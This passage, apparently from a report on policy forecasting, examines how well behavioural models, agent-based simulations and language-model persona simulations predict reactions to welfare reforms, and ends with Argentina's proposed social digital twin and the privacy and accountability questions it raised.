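PROGRESA, which Mexico launched in 1997, paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 506 villages to the programme or a control group. Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, used this trial to test a behavioural model. They fitted the model without any data from after the payments began in the treated villages, then compared its predictions with the measured effect.

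In the model, a couple decides each year whether to try for another baby and whether each child will go to school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work for pay. The researchers fitted the model to families that had not received a school subsidy, so they estimated how families would respond to one from differences in children's wages, which a child gives up the chance to earn by going to school.

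Suppose, with invented numbers, that parents earn 1,000 pesos and their child could earn 300. With a school subsidy of 100, the family has 1,100 pesos if the child studies and 1,300 if the child works. An unsubsidised family in which the parents earn 1,100 and the child could earn 200 has the same two totals. How often such families choose school is therefore a guide to what subsidised families would do. This assumes that families treat a peso from the programme like any other peso.

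*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) is an earlier version of the study. Its model predicted that the payments would raise school attendance by 10.1 percentage points among girls aged 12 to 15 in the treated villages. The trial's estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison. The predictions for girls in the control villages were slightly below that range.

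The model did worse for boys. It predicted an effect about as large as the one for girls, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet the predicted level of attendance for boys in the treated villages was within one percentage point of the actual level, so checking only attendance levels would have hidden the model's error about the effect of the payments. The model also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 percentage points for children who had finished primary school but had fallen behind, although the trial's own estimates for this group were imprecise.

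This was still an unusually demanding test, but the researchers already knew something about PROGRESA's effects when they built the model, because by 2000 Todd had co-written an analysis of the programme's long-run impact. They also restricted their analysis to landless households.

A model that passes such a test can help answer questions that the trial could not. Mexican law barred the government from offering eligible families different payment schedules, so the trial tested only one. Nearly all children already attended the early grades, so payments for those grades mostly just added to family income. Todd and Wolpin simulated dropping these payments and spending the money on larger ones for later grades. At the same cost, the gain in completed schooling was about 25 per cent larger, or an extra 0.14 years for girls and 0.11 for boys. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago built a quite different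 model of the same programme and also found a large benefit from this change. Their agreement makes the result more credible, but both models used data from the same programme, so they could share an error.

### Personal Independence Payment

In April 2013, the UK began replacing Disability Living Allowance (DLA) with Personal Independence Payment (PIP) for people of working age. Both benefits help with the extra costs of disability, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) intended PIP to cut spending by 20 per cent. *DWP's PIP disaster costs have gone up instead of down*, an account of official findings by the claimant-advice site Benefits and Work, reports that the change was due to finish by 2015–16 but was only two-thirds complete by 2017–18, when the cost was 15 to 20 per cent higher than the projected cost of keeping DLA.

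Delay can't explain this result, because a slow rollout would shrink the saving but not turn it into an extra cost. If savings had kept pace with the rollout, spending would have been about 13 per cent lower (two-thirds of 20 per cent). Either PIP paid out more than the government had assumed, or the projection for DLA was too low.

Press reports give different figures for the saving that was forecast but not achieved. The Independent's *Government fails to deliver £4bn savings after cutting disability benefit* reports that early forecasts put spending on disability benefits in 2018–19 at £13.6 billion, while the later figure was about £18 billion. The Canary (2019) quotes a Guardian report of an expected saving of £2 billion by 2018. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the size of a saving depends on the year and the baseline.

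The official assessment came from the OBR, which also certifies the government's costings. Its *Welfare trends report* (2019) explains that PIP's effects on the public finances differed significantly from those expected at the start, which led to systematic under-forecasting. Sampling error would be unlikely to push one forecast after another in the same direction. PIP also changed the test that decides who qualifies, so the forecast needed an assumption about how many people would pass. Even a model that matched the DLA caseload perfectly could have been wrong about this.

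### The Lucas critique and the reply

The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that forecasts of reforms can be unreliable because relationships estimated from past data depend on the policies in force at the time. People plan around the existing rules, so when the rules change, they change their plans, and the old relationships may no longer hold. A model could therefore fit decades of data and still fail to predict the effects of the first big reform.

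A similar problem arose in TRIM2, but with state governments instead of families. States could choose whether to extend AFDC to two-parent families with an unemployed parent. The model was built on the assumption that states that did so were generous, and that more of their other eligible families would claim too. When officials simulated a law requiring every state to offer the extension, the model also raised take-up among other families in states that had not previously offered it. This increase was unjustified, because a legal requirement does not make a state more generous. Analysts at the Congressional Budget Office noticed the problem because their own model showed no such increase.

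One answer to Lucas is to model people's preferences and budgets, in the hope that a reform changes only their budgets. Todd and Wolpin call this stability of preferences a critical feature of their approach. The PROGRESA model assumes that the subsidy changed a family's budget but not its preferences. The results for girls support that assumption, but those for boys give some reason to doubt it. Static models don't estimate reactions, but this doesn't answer Lucas, because they still assume that people will behave as they did under the old rules.

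A more modest reply is that a model only has to be better than deciding without one. Legislators have to choose in any case, and the National Research Council points out that back-of-the-envelope estimates contain errors too. Expert opinion can also be wrong, as the long-standing belief about AFDC take-up showed.

The researchers who tested TRIM2 also tried the simplest possible forecast, that nothing would change after 1983. This guess was off by 98,000 for the number of participants, which was closer than many versions of the model. For total benefits, it was off by $2.5 billion, while even the worst version of the model was off by only about $1.2 billion. The model's clearest advantage was in describing who received AFDC. The table compares the no-change guess with eight of the 16 versions, using chi-square statistics to measure the mismatch with the actual 1987 caseload. Lower scores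 are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Characteristic | Eight TRIM2 versions | No-change guess |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of adults | 8 to 51 | 438 |
| Race of family head | 5 to 16 | 493 |
| Size of benefit | 50 to 127 | 2,015 |
| Gross income | 287 to 508 | 259 |

The reply seems correct for most questions about who receives a benefit, but not always for the size of the caseload. The test is also only partial, because a no-change guess is not the same as an experienced official's judgement, and the panel did not ask any officials for forecasts.

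It is especially hard to tell whether a model did better than the alternative when its estimate stops a reform. In 1988, TRIM2's high estimate of the cost of a national minimum AFDC benefit helped defeat the proposal in Congress. The minimum never took effect, so there was no actual cost to compare with the estimate.

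## Simulating how people will react: agent-based models and language models

Behavioural models like the one Todd and Wolpin built for PROGRESA can predict reactions to a reform, but they need detailed data on families' past choices. Two other methods produce reactions more directly. Agent-based models use rules that a modeller writes, and language-model simulations use the answers of a large language model. Researchers can also combine the two by letting a language model control the agents.

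### One round of an agent-based model

An agent-based model contains agents, an environment, rules for how the agents interact, and time that moves forward in steps. At each step the computer applies the rules to every agent, and the results become the starting point for the next step.

*Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (Ahrweiler and Gilbert, 2026) brings together models of welfare and asylum decisions in Spain, Germany, Estonia, Iran and India. The Spanish model, by Sabater and colleagues, simulates social services in Catalonia. It uses six of the 13 aspects of life that social workers rate on a form called the Self-Sufficiency Matrix: income, housing, work and training, mental health, physical health, and number of dependants. Each gets a score from 1 to 5, so an applicant's total lies between 6 and 30. In the model, a higher score means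 greater need.

The simulation has 20 applicants and five clerks, and runs for 100 rounds, each representing a day. In each round:

1. Applicants who score 2 or less on all six aspects stay at home. The computer sends everyone else to a clerk at random.
2. The clerk applies a set of rules to decide whether the applicant qualifies.
3. The model pays successful applicants in order of need. Each gets an amount equal to their total score, until the day's budget runs out.
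4. Scores change. Applicants who got support improve by one point on one aspect. Those who did not get worse by one point on one aspect, and on every aspect where they already score 4 or more. There is also a 10 per cent chance of a random improvement and a 10 per cent chance of a random setback.
5. If anyone is in critical need at the end of the day, the next day's budget shrinks. The run stops when no budget is left.

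In an invented example, the budget is 40 and three successful applicants have scores of 22, 18 and 15. The first two use up the budget, and their scores fall to 21 and 17, leaving random changes aside. The third gets nothing. Their housing score rises from 4 to 5, another aspect gets worse by a point, and their total rises from 15 to 17. The three applicants' combined need is still 55 after the round, although the service has spent 40. A static microsimulation would not show this, because its households do not compete for a fixed budget or get worse while they wait.

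### What the welfare models were for

The Catalan researchers turned the model into a game in which social workers and other participants could change the rules for assessing applicants. Sabater and colleagues report results for 12 applicants after one round. Under the original rules, eight got worse and four improved. Under the revised rules, all 12 improved, which the researchers describe as highly effective. But the applicants started with different scores in the two runs, and the model makes everyone who receives support improve, apart from random changes. The comparison therefore describes who got support in the simulation and is not evidence that the support would help real people.

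The researchers wanted the models to give people who work in a system a way to see its rules and argue about them. Martha Bicket, who reviews the Spanish, Estonian and German models in the book, writes that they "were not designed to predict real-world outcomes". The approach worked quite well in Catalonia. In the game, real social workers reached different decisions about identical applicants even though they were using the same form, and they said that they routinely considered things the form leaves out.

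The Catalan team then used data from the revised rules to train a prototype neural network for assessing individual applicants. A population simulation can show how such rules would divide a budget, but not whether the tool would assess a particular person correctly. Only the Spanish project reached the prototype stage. In Estonia, the researchers had little information about the real algorithm and little access to people in the employment service, so university students played the game instead.

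The German asylum model shows how easily an assumption can look like a result. Its builders assumed that if an official is overloaded, a refused applicant has a 70 per cent chance of appealing and an appeal has a 70 per cent chance of success. They then ran the model 1,000 times at each of four limits on how many cases an official could handle before becoming overloaded. The share of appeals that succeeded fell from 56 per cent at the lowest limit to about 50 per cent at the highest. The model would have produced such a fall whether or not workload affects real decisions, because the effect was built into its rules. Bicket concludes that the model is at best a tool for exploring the general issues in such a system.

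Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, explain that modellers often chose the rules for agent-based models because they seemed sensible, without much data or theory to support them. With enough adjustable settings, a model could match nearly any data. Critics also found the agents too simple to stand in for people. Interest in the method stalled after 2010, then revived when language models seemed to offer realistic behaviour without handwritten rules.

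### One run of a language-model simulation

In *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026) simulated what Dutch tenants think about energy-saving renovations. Their example run begins with a profile of a tenant who generally supports renovation but worries about higher rent, and who cares most about direct gains such as comfort and lower energy use.

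The researchers put this profile into a prompt, the text they send to the language model. The prompt also contains an instruction to answer as this one resident, a short list of things to consider (effort, uncertainty, personal gains), and a question from a real survey. The question is how much the tenant cares about having a home that is warmer in winter and cooler in summer, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a lot). The model writes a few sentences in the tenant's voice, weighing comfort against the risk of a rent increase, then answers 4.

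Finally, the analyst repeats the process for many profiles and averages the answers, or counts how many profiles gave each one. If some kinds of people are too rare among the profiles, the analyst can give them more weight, as in a microsimulation. To estimate a policy's effect, the analyst collects answers with and without the policy described in the prompt, then takes the difference between the two averages.

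The sentences about comfort and rent are not evidence that a real tenant would answer 4, even though they sound like something a tenant would say. Xia and colleagues checked the models' answers against survey data from 1,068 tenants, which contained about 40,500 question-answer pairs. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo with prompts alone, and two small open models that they also trained on survey answers. The models' answers were consistently more accurate when the profiles included the costs and benefits a tenant saw in renovation than when they included only demographic details such as age.

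This result is favourable, and in practice it means that a simulation of benefit claimants would probably need data on what they find difficult about claiming, as well as on their age. But some of the improvement may be circular, because the researchers assigned profiles partly from tenants' own survey patterns. A profile could already include the fact that a tenant values comfort when the question was about comfort. The study also tested only survey answers, so it cannot show whether the method predicts how tenants would act if a landlord offered them a renovation.

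### Echo and the testing of government messages

Singapore uses language-model personas more narrowly, to test draft announcements. An official pastes the text into an app called Echo, and personas representing different kinds of Singaporean respond to it. The app can also check pictures. GovTech Singapore built the personas from focus group transcripts so that their responses would reflect opinions real people had expressed.

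The developers tried Echo on a sample Budget announcement about a $2 billion top-up to a scheme that helps employers pay for wage increases for lower-paid workers. The small-business owner persona objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the demands on staff. Another persona, which the team calls the critical intellectual, asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. Clearer wording might deal with the business owner's objection, but the question about funding is about the policy itself.

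GovTech Singapore says that the personas do not represent public opinion and that officials should treat their reactions as hypotheses. Officials are meant to use Echo to decide what to ask before they run focus groups, which can take months to organise and analyse. The personas don't need to show accurately how common an objection is for this purpose, and an official who follows up a concern that nobody has loses only a little time. A lack of objections is much weaker evidence, because the personas may not reproduce reactions to subjects that the original focus groups never discussed.

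In the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing warn that simulated opinion could gradually replace interviews and focus groups. They describe how the news site Axios cited findings about public trust in doctors and nurses from a company called Aaru. The findings turned out to come from simulations, and nobody had surveyed real people.

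### Why realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Suppose people's average score on some measure is 50 without a policy and 60 with it, and a simulation gives 55 and 57. The first simulated score is only 5 points too high and the second only 3 points too low, but together these errors shrink the policy's estimated effect from 10 points to 2.

| | Without the policy | With the policy | Effect |
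|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real people | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Simulation | 55 | 57 | 2 |
| A less realistic simulation | 70 | 80 | 10 |

The error in the effect is the error with the policy minus the error without it:

(57 − 60) − (55 − 50) = −3 − 5 = −8

The simulation in the last row is 20 points too high in both conditions, but it gets the effect exactly right because the errors cancel. Errors in a microsimulation often cancel in the same way. We can be less sure that a language model's errors will, because the prompt has to change to describe the policy, and that change may introduce an error of its own.

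Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how much this matters in practice. They used a randomised experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change or were in a control group. The experiment measured three outcomes:

- belief in climate change, from 0 to 100
- support for climate policies, from 0 to 100
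- action, through a task in which participants could earn the planting of up to eight trees, which the researchers converted to a scale of 0 to 100

Li and Ji used three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate each participant. The profiles included the participants' age, gender, country, education, household possessions, social status, political views, and their estimate of the share of climate scientists who agreed that humans were causing climate change. If a participant had received a message, the researchers added it to the prompt.

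They measured realism by the average gap between each person's real and simulated scores. To measure accuracy about effects, they calculated the difference between the treated and control groups in both the real and the simulated data, then took the gap between the two differences. They also made predictions with two ordinary statistical methods, linear regression and a variant called LASSO.

| Average error, in percentage points | Language models | Statistical methods |
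|---|---:|---:|
| Individual scores | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were almost as good as the statistical methods at predicting individual scores, but their errors in predicting effects were about twice as large. The comparison somewhat favors the statistical methods, because Li and Ji fitted them to real answers from people who had received each message. A government wouldn't have such answers before trying a policy. The figures still show that a model can score well for realism while making large errors about effects.

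Attempts to make the simulated answers more realistic could make the estimates of effects less accurate. Li and Ji used only the control group to select two ways of improving the prompts, as an analyst without trial results would have to. One added the real answers of six similar people from the same country. This gave the most realistic scores for all three models, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For action, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The errors grew even though the examples for treated participants came from people who had seen the same kind of experimental condition.

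The other method asked the model to work out a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. It reduced the error in estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations, to an overall average of 5.4 to 5.8 points. Its results for realism were mixed, so an analyst who chose prompts by realism would probably have rejected the better method.

Realism was also a poor guide to which countries' effects the models predicted accurately. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, where 1 means they always rose together and 0 means they were unrelated. Of the ten countries where GPT was most realistic, only three were among the ten where it predicted effects most accurately. Li and Ji found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, which had 20,785 participants in total.

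This seems to be partly because the models tied actions too closely to opinions. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with action at just 0.11, compared with 0.39 in GPT's basic simulation and 0.75 with the prompt about values. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite case, the simulated opinions generally shifted in the expected direction, but the simulated actions changed inconsistently.

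This is a serious problem for social policy, whose results often depend on whether people claim a benefit or take a job, not just on whether they approve of the policy. But the study covered only climate change, and its three models were small and well behind the best available by late 2026. Newer models may do better. An official can find out only by comparing the models' estimated effects with those measured in real trials.

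### More favourable tests

Language models have done better in some comparisons with experiments. Li and Ji cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues, which reports that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. They also cite a large replication of psychology and management experiments by Cui and colleagues (2025). According to Li and Ji, such simulations can correctly predict the direction of effects, and sometimes their ranking, while exaggerating their size.

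Whether that is good enough depends on the decision. An official with ten draft letters encouraging people to claim a benefit could use a reliable ranking to choose three for a real trial. A finance ministry needs to know how many more people will claim, which a ranking can't show. Li and Ji accept using simulated effects to screen ideas before human studies, and recommend checking them against real experiments wherever possible.

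In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), from the consultancy PwC, tested a simulation against observed behaviour instead of survey answers. They wanted to predict how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements under COVID-19 restrictions. Unlike Argentina's digital twin of society, theirs is not meant to run on government records. They wrote ten personas to reflect the country's population. For each date, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite a persona and the strictness of the restrictions, and the model returned the probability of activities such as going to work.

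The researchers averaged the ten answers and converted them into a prediction:

ŷₖ = αₖp̄ₖ + βₖ

Here p̄ₖ is the average probability for activity k, and ŷₖ is the predicted change from early 2020 in Google's data on people's movements. The researchers chose αₖ and βₖ to fit data from April 2020 to March 2021, and limited the predictions to a plausible range. They tested the predictions on data from October 2021 onwards and compared them with a conventional machine-learning forecast. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large errors.

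| Type of place | Conventional forecast | Language-model simulation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workplaces | 70.45 | 7.55 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.17 | 14.42 |
| Parks | 28.05 | 18.91 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.31 | 45.67 |
| Public transport stations | 38.72 | 52.55 |
| Homes | 6.13 | 15.41 |
| Average | 32.47 | 25.75 |

The simulation's average error was 20.7 per cent lower than the conventional forecast's. It did better in three categories and worse in three. Koaik and colleagues suggest that language models are good at predicting activities that people decide about in response to a policy, and worse at predicting routines. That may be right, but the overall result depends on workplaces, where the conventional forecast did extremely badly. Without that category, the simulation's average error would be 29.4 and the conventional forecast's 24.9.

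The simulation's accuracy also depended heavily on past data. Without the conversion step, its error was 78.3, far worse than the conventional forecast's. A government considering an entirely new benefit would have no earlier responses to fit. The test used only ten personas and ten dates. Gemini's training data probably included text about the pandemic, and the prompts gave the date, so its output may have reflected information about what had happened.

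The researchers also varied the strictness of the restrictions in the simulation for a day in April 2020. At the actual level of 90 out of 100, 93 per cent of simulated people stayed at home. This fell to 73 per cent at 60 and rose to 95 per cent at 100. The pattern is plausible, but nobody observed what people would have done at 60 or 100 on that day. Koaik and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not establish causal effects.

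### Stereotypes and missing variation

A simulation can match a group's average and still misrepresent its members. Larooij and Törnberg report that language models often produce exaggerated stereotypes when researchers ask them to answer as members of a group. Xia and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey answers matched broad averages but varied too little, and changed when the researchers altered the prompts. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also lists a lack of behavioural diversity among the main concerns about the method.

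Missing variation can badly distort an estimate of how many people will claim a benefit. Suppose 100 people are entitled to £40 a week, and each claims only if this outweighs the trouble of applying. For half of them the trouble is equivalent to £10 a week, and for the other half, perhaps because of illness or poor English, it is equivalent to £50. Only the first 50 people claim. If a language model gives all 100 simulated people a figure close to the average of £30, all of them claim. If the benefit were £20, the simulation would instead underestimate claims, because the same 50 real people would claim but none of the simulated people would. This is the same problem Orcutt found with totals, although here the simulation appears to contain individuals.

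A stereotype may misrepresent the people a policy most needs to reach. If every simulated pensioner struggles with websites, an official may overestimate how common the problem is among pensioners and overlook younger people who have it too. Language models also tend to write more politely and at greater length than people, as Larooij and Törnberg note in the published version of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. A tool for testing messages could therefore understate how angry an announcement will make people.

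In Li and Ji's study, more detailed prompts improved realism most in richer countries and those with more internet access. Improvements in predicting effects did not follow the same pattern. Checking that a simulation represents a disadvantaged group realistically is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the simulation can predict how a policy would affect that group.

### How researchers check these simulations

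For their review, Larooij and Törnberg searched a database of academic papers in March 2025 and followed up the references. They selected 35 studies in which several agents controlled by language models interacted in order to reproduce human social behaviour. The studies used five kinds of check:

- asking people, or another language model, whether the behaviour seemed plausible
- looking for well-known social patterns in the results
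- comparing the simulation with earlier models
- comparing it with data from real people
- testing whether the results were internally consistent, for example when settings changed

Many studies tested only whether their agents were believable. In one, researchers created an artificial version of the discussion site Reddit and asked people whether they could tell its conversations from real ones. Such a test may be suitable for producing convincing conversation, but it provides almost no evidence about how a population would respond to a benefit cut.

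Larooij and Törnberg judged the studies by whether the check matched the simulation's purpose, whether it used evidence from real people, and whether the results held up over repeated runs. They concluded that even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that the models were accurate enough for their purpose. They also point out that language models are trained on scientific literature, so if simulated people form the same kind of network that sociologists have described, the model may just be reproducing a known finding. One person classified all the studies, and the review predates work from 2026, but its criteria remain useful for judging newer simulations. Other researchers have gone further and proposed conditions that a simulation should meet before officials use it.

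### What one group of officials would accept

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a simulation developed over 16 months with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The team worked for the university, not a government, but had to plan for events that nobody could safely test.

In the first version, 100 agents controlled by a language model discussed an emergency announcement online and sometimes spread misinformation. The officials considered the subject important but doubted that the simulation would be useful, because they could not see private conversations from past emergencies and so could not tell whether the simulated ones were realistic. They found simulations useful only where they could compare the simulated behaviour with experience, observation or records, a requirement that Li and colleagues call a "validation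 filter".

The team therefore switched to the university's graduation ceremony, an annual event that the researchers could watch. They began with 500 agents in a simplified stadium. The officials pointed out that it lacked details such as narrow aisles, people with limited mobility and the volunteers who direct the crowd. The team added these details in a version with 3,000 agents, and the officials began using recordings of it to train volunteers.

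The researchers then observed the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of the people there were students' relatives and friends, and the worst congestion occurred where students went to find them. The simulation had included no families. This was its most important omission, and the officials had found the simulation credible enough for training before anyone noticed it. The researchers added families and increased the number of agents to about 13,000 to match the size of the real event. GPT-4.1 controlled the agents' decisions and messages, while ordinary rules controlled their physical movement. The officials judged that the new version matched the usual flow of the crowd.

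The team used this version to compare evacuation plans. In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit cut the time to evacuate 80 per cent of people by 23 per cent, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The university began a formal review of whether it could open the exit. It also adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different types of emergency.

The observation in May covered people leaving an ordinary ceremony, not fleeing a storm or a bomb threat. Because the officials trusted the simulation of the routine case, they also trusted its simulations of emergencies, and Li and colleagues treat this as one of the ways the simulation became useful. But the observation is incomplete evidence for the emergencies, because frightened people may behave quite differently. The result for the exit is probably more reliable than a prediction about panic or rumours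 would be, since it depends largely on where the crowd gets stuck, which the researchers had seen for themselves.

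## A digital twin of society built from government records

The university's emergency planners trusted their crowd simulation more once researchers had compared it with a real ceremony. A digital twin is meant to make such comparisons routine. It is a model of a real system that its operators regularly update with data from that system, so they can see when the model no longer matches it. *Gemelo Digital Social, la IA que propuso el Gobierno para mejorar políticas* (2026), an article on the Argentine business news site Punto Biz, lists industry, energy, transport and aerospace among the fields where twins are common. A factory's twin might take readings from a pump every minute and estimate when the pump will fail. A social digital twin would try to do something similar for households, schools and benefits, using records that government agencies already hold.

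### The parts of a social twin

To simulate how a benefit change affects teenagers' schooling, the operators need to have records linked across agencies. The tax agency holds a family's declared earnings, the social security agency holds its benefit records, and the school holds its children's attendance records.

Joining government records requires a shared identifier, such as the number on Argentina's national identity document. If a clerk mistypes it, the record is matched to the wrong person or to nobody. In a payroll file covering 10 million workers, a 1 per cent failure rate would make about 100,000 people seem to have no wage, and the twin would overestimate the cost of a benefit for people without work. Analysts could check a sample of records, estimate the error rate and correct the total, but they still wouldn't know which people's wages were missing.

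The twin's main advantage over a survey is that it could add new payments every month. But it would still miss anything agencies don't record. Argentina has many workers who are paid in cash, and they have no payroll record however often the ministry updates the file.

The twin also needs a model of behaviour, because records show only what people did under the rules of the time. Lucas's objection therefore applies to a twin as much as to an older model. Fresh data would reveal a bad forecast sooner, but only after the policy had started.

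Finally, officials need a scenario interface, a screen where they can change a rule and compare the result with a baseline. Unless it also shows the assumptions about behaviour, they can't tell a figure based on a randomised trial from one based on a guess.

### Totals and personal files

A ministry can do a good deal of planning with aggregate statistics, such as the number of children in each district whose families receive a benefit. However, if a table shows one disability claimant in a small village, the neighbours may know who it is. Statisticians can reduce this risk by merging or hiding small numbers, but a district may still suffer if the statistics lead officials to label it a problem.

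Linked personal files are riskier than separate ones because they combine facts that a person gave to different agencies for different reasons. A thief or a curious official needs to get into only one system to see them all. Removing names gives limited protection, since a date of birth, a town and the number of children may be enough to identify a family.

Updating the twin makes anonymity harder still. To add January's payment to the same file as December's, the ministry has to give each person a lasting code, and anyone who can reproduce the code can trace the file back to the person. Such data are pseudonymised, which protects people less than anonymity does. The ministry could link the records once and destroy the codes, but it would then have a snapshot it could not update rather than a twin. Or it could keep an invented population and reweight it each month to match new official totals,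 much as DWP reweights its survey. This would avoid personal files, though the model would be unreliable for combinations of circumstances that no official table covers.

Projects called "twins" use different kinds of data. Madrid's city council is planning a virtual replica of the city's facilities, equipment and infrastructure. El Español's *¿Y si pudiera haber gemelos digitales de nuestro contexto vital?* (2026) describes a Spanish and Portuguese project that aims to personalise primary care with data on each patient's social circumstances.

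### From a forecast to a list of names

Suppose a ministry wants to know how many pupils in a district will leave school early, so that it can decide where to send extra teachers. If the twin holds a file on each pupil, it can estimate a probability pᵢ for pupil i and add these up:

Expected number of leavers = Σᵢ pᵢ

The ministry needs only the total. But each pᵢ is a risk score, and the software has to calculate all of them to produce the total. In this invented district there are four pupils:

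| Pupil | Estimated probability of leaving | What happens |
|---|---:|---|
| A | 0.7 | Stays |
| B | 0.1 | Leaves |
| C | 0.1 | Stays |
| D | 0.1 | Stays |
| Total | 1.0 | One leaves |

The twin correctly forecasts that one person will leave, so it works as a planning tool. It fails as a guide to individuals because it ranks A as the most likely to leave, but B is the one who leaves. Accurate totals are therefore no reason to trust the individual scores.

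The forecast can easily be turned into a list of pupils. A school inspector asks which pupils are behind the district's high figure, and an analyst sends the column of probabilities. Nobody has collected new data, bought another system or asked legislators for permission, and both officials may assume that the original approval covers this use. This is an accountability gap, because nobody had to justify turning a planning tool into a profiling tool.

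Data protection law tries to prevent this by limiting the use of data for new purposes. According to Punto Biz, Argentina's Law 25.326 allows an agency to reuse data it collected for one function only if the new use has a compatible legal justification. The site also reports that a recent Supreme Court ruling tightened the limits on reusing details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, that people had given the state in official procedures. The rule is easier to apply when one agency hands a file to another than when someone runs a different query on a file that hasn't moved.

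Some systems classify individuals from the start. Amnistía Internacional's *Colombia* (2026) examines SISBÉN, Colombia's main system for using administrative records and statistical models to classify people for social programmes. According to Acento's *Se agrava la exclusión al automatizar la protección social* (2026), Amnesty found that opaque algorithms, together with tight budgets, leave millions of Colombians in poverty without help. Venturini argues in the opinion column *El porvenir de la vigilancia* (2026) that the control that comes from prediction affects some people more than others. A welfare ministry's records give this some support, since they describe people who claim benefits in far more detail than people who don't.

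### Argentina's announcement

Argentina's Ministry of Human Capital, which runs social policy, presented its Gemelo Digital Social (social digital twin) on 22 May 2026. President Javier Milei posted the launch video on X the same day and wrote that the country was leading "the social future" for the first time. *La oscura historia de los dobles digitales* (Rodríguez Nazer, 2026) describes a digital image of the minister, Sandra Pettovello, among officials whose nameplates identify them as representatives of the European Union, the United Nations Development Programme and the government of Singapore.

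The ministry argued that the state reacts to social problems when it could anticipate them, and that it already holds a great deal of information, scattered among agencies. If the state organized this information and simulated policies before adopting them, the ministry said, it could base decisions on evidence and prevent harm. Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina to implement digital system that will use citizens’ data* (2026) reports the ministry's assurance that all the data would be anonymous and that it would use them only to create evidence-based policies.

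Part of the case for a digital twin is strong, because administrative records have already reduced the undercount of benefits in the UK's household survey, and a ministry that doesn't know who receives its benefits will estimate the cost of reforms badly. The rest of the case depends on whether the twin can predict how people will behave.

Press reports based on official sources listed four functions for the twin: to describe social conditions, explain their causes, predict what would happen under given conditions, and prescribe the best use of resources. Linked records are enough only for the first. The fourth also requires a political decision about what "best" means. Suppose 100,000 pesos are available, ten families are each 10,000 pesos below the poverty line, and one family is 100,000 below it. The software can allocate the money to the ten families if the objective is to bring as many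 as possible up to the line, or all of it to the one if the objective is to help the poorest.

The ministry planned to begin with an internal assessment and a survey of existing databases. It would then hold working groups with public bodies, companies and academics, choose the technology, and discuss privacy, ethics and the legal framework. It did not say whether the twin would use aggregate data or build profiles of individuals or groups.

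### Requests for information

Fundación Vía Libre, an Argentine digital rights organisation, filed a freedom of information request asking which personal data the ministry would use, whether these would include sensitive data or private databases, and which agencies would supply the data. It also asked about the legal basis, security, audits and safeguards against discrimination.

Many people suspected a connection with Palantir, the US data analysis company co-founded by Peter Thiel, who had met Milei in late April. The ministry denied that the twin belonged to any company or person. It said the project was at a preliminary stage, and that the ministry would lead it and did not plan to contract all of it out. AIthropology Lab's *Palantir y el gemelo que todavía no existe* (2026) traces Palantir's earlier interest in Argentina, including contacts with officials in 2017 and a trademark registration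 in 2022, but accepts that neither proves a contract with the state.

Five deputies put 42 questions to the government in a draft resolution in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2026), the lower house of Congress. They covered five main subjects:

| Subject | What the deputies asked |
|---|---|
| Authority | Which body is responsible, and what decrees, agreements or contracts exist? |
| Cost | What will each stage cost, and which budget lines or loans will pay for it? |
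| Data | Will the twin use tax, health, biometric, location or social media data, among others, and what law allows each? |
| Outside audit | Can independent bodies, universities or Congress inspect the code and the models? |
| Appeal | How can people see and correct their data, challenge an automated decision and get a human review? |

The deputies also asked whether the twin would profile people and whether police or intelligence agencies would have access. The questions are better than the attached explanatory text, which wrongly dates the first announcements to 2025 and misdescribes the Fragile Families Challenge, a research contest in predicting children's lives. But the deputies did not directly ask how the ministry would compare the twin's forecasts with what later happened, so the government could answer all 42 questions without showing that the twin worked.

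Esteban Paulón, one of the five, submitted 14 questions of his own in another draft at the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación. He asked who would choose the objectives the twin optimises and whether people could opt out. An opt-out would protect those who used it but make the simulated population less complete, especially if people with reason to fear the state were the most likely to leave. Paulón acknowledged that AI could legitimately improve public administration. Rossi and García (2026) proposed summoning Pettovello to explain the project in person. This would have come closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because deputies could have followed up an evasive answer.

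According to iProfesional's *El proyecto de IA del Gobierno abre un debate sobre privacidad* (2026), the ministry had released no technical details by mid-July, and a request Paulón promoted in the Chamber had received no answer.

### "There is nothing"

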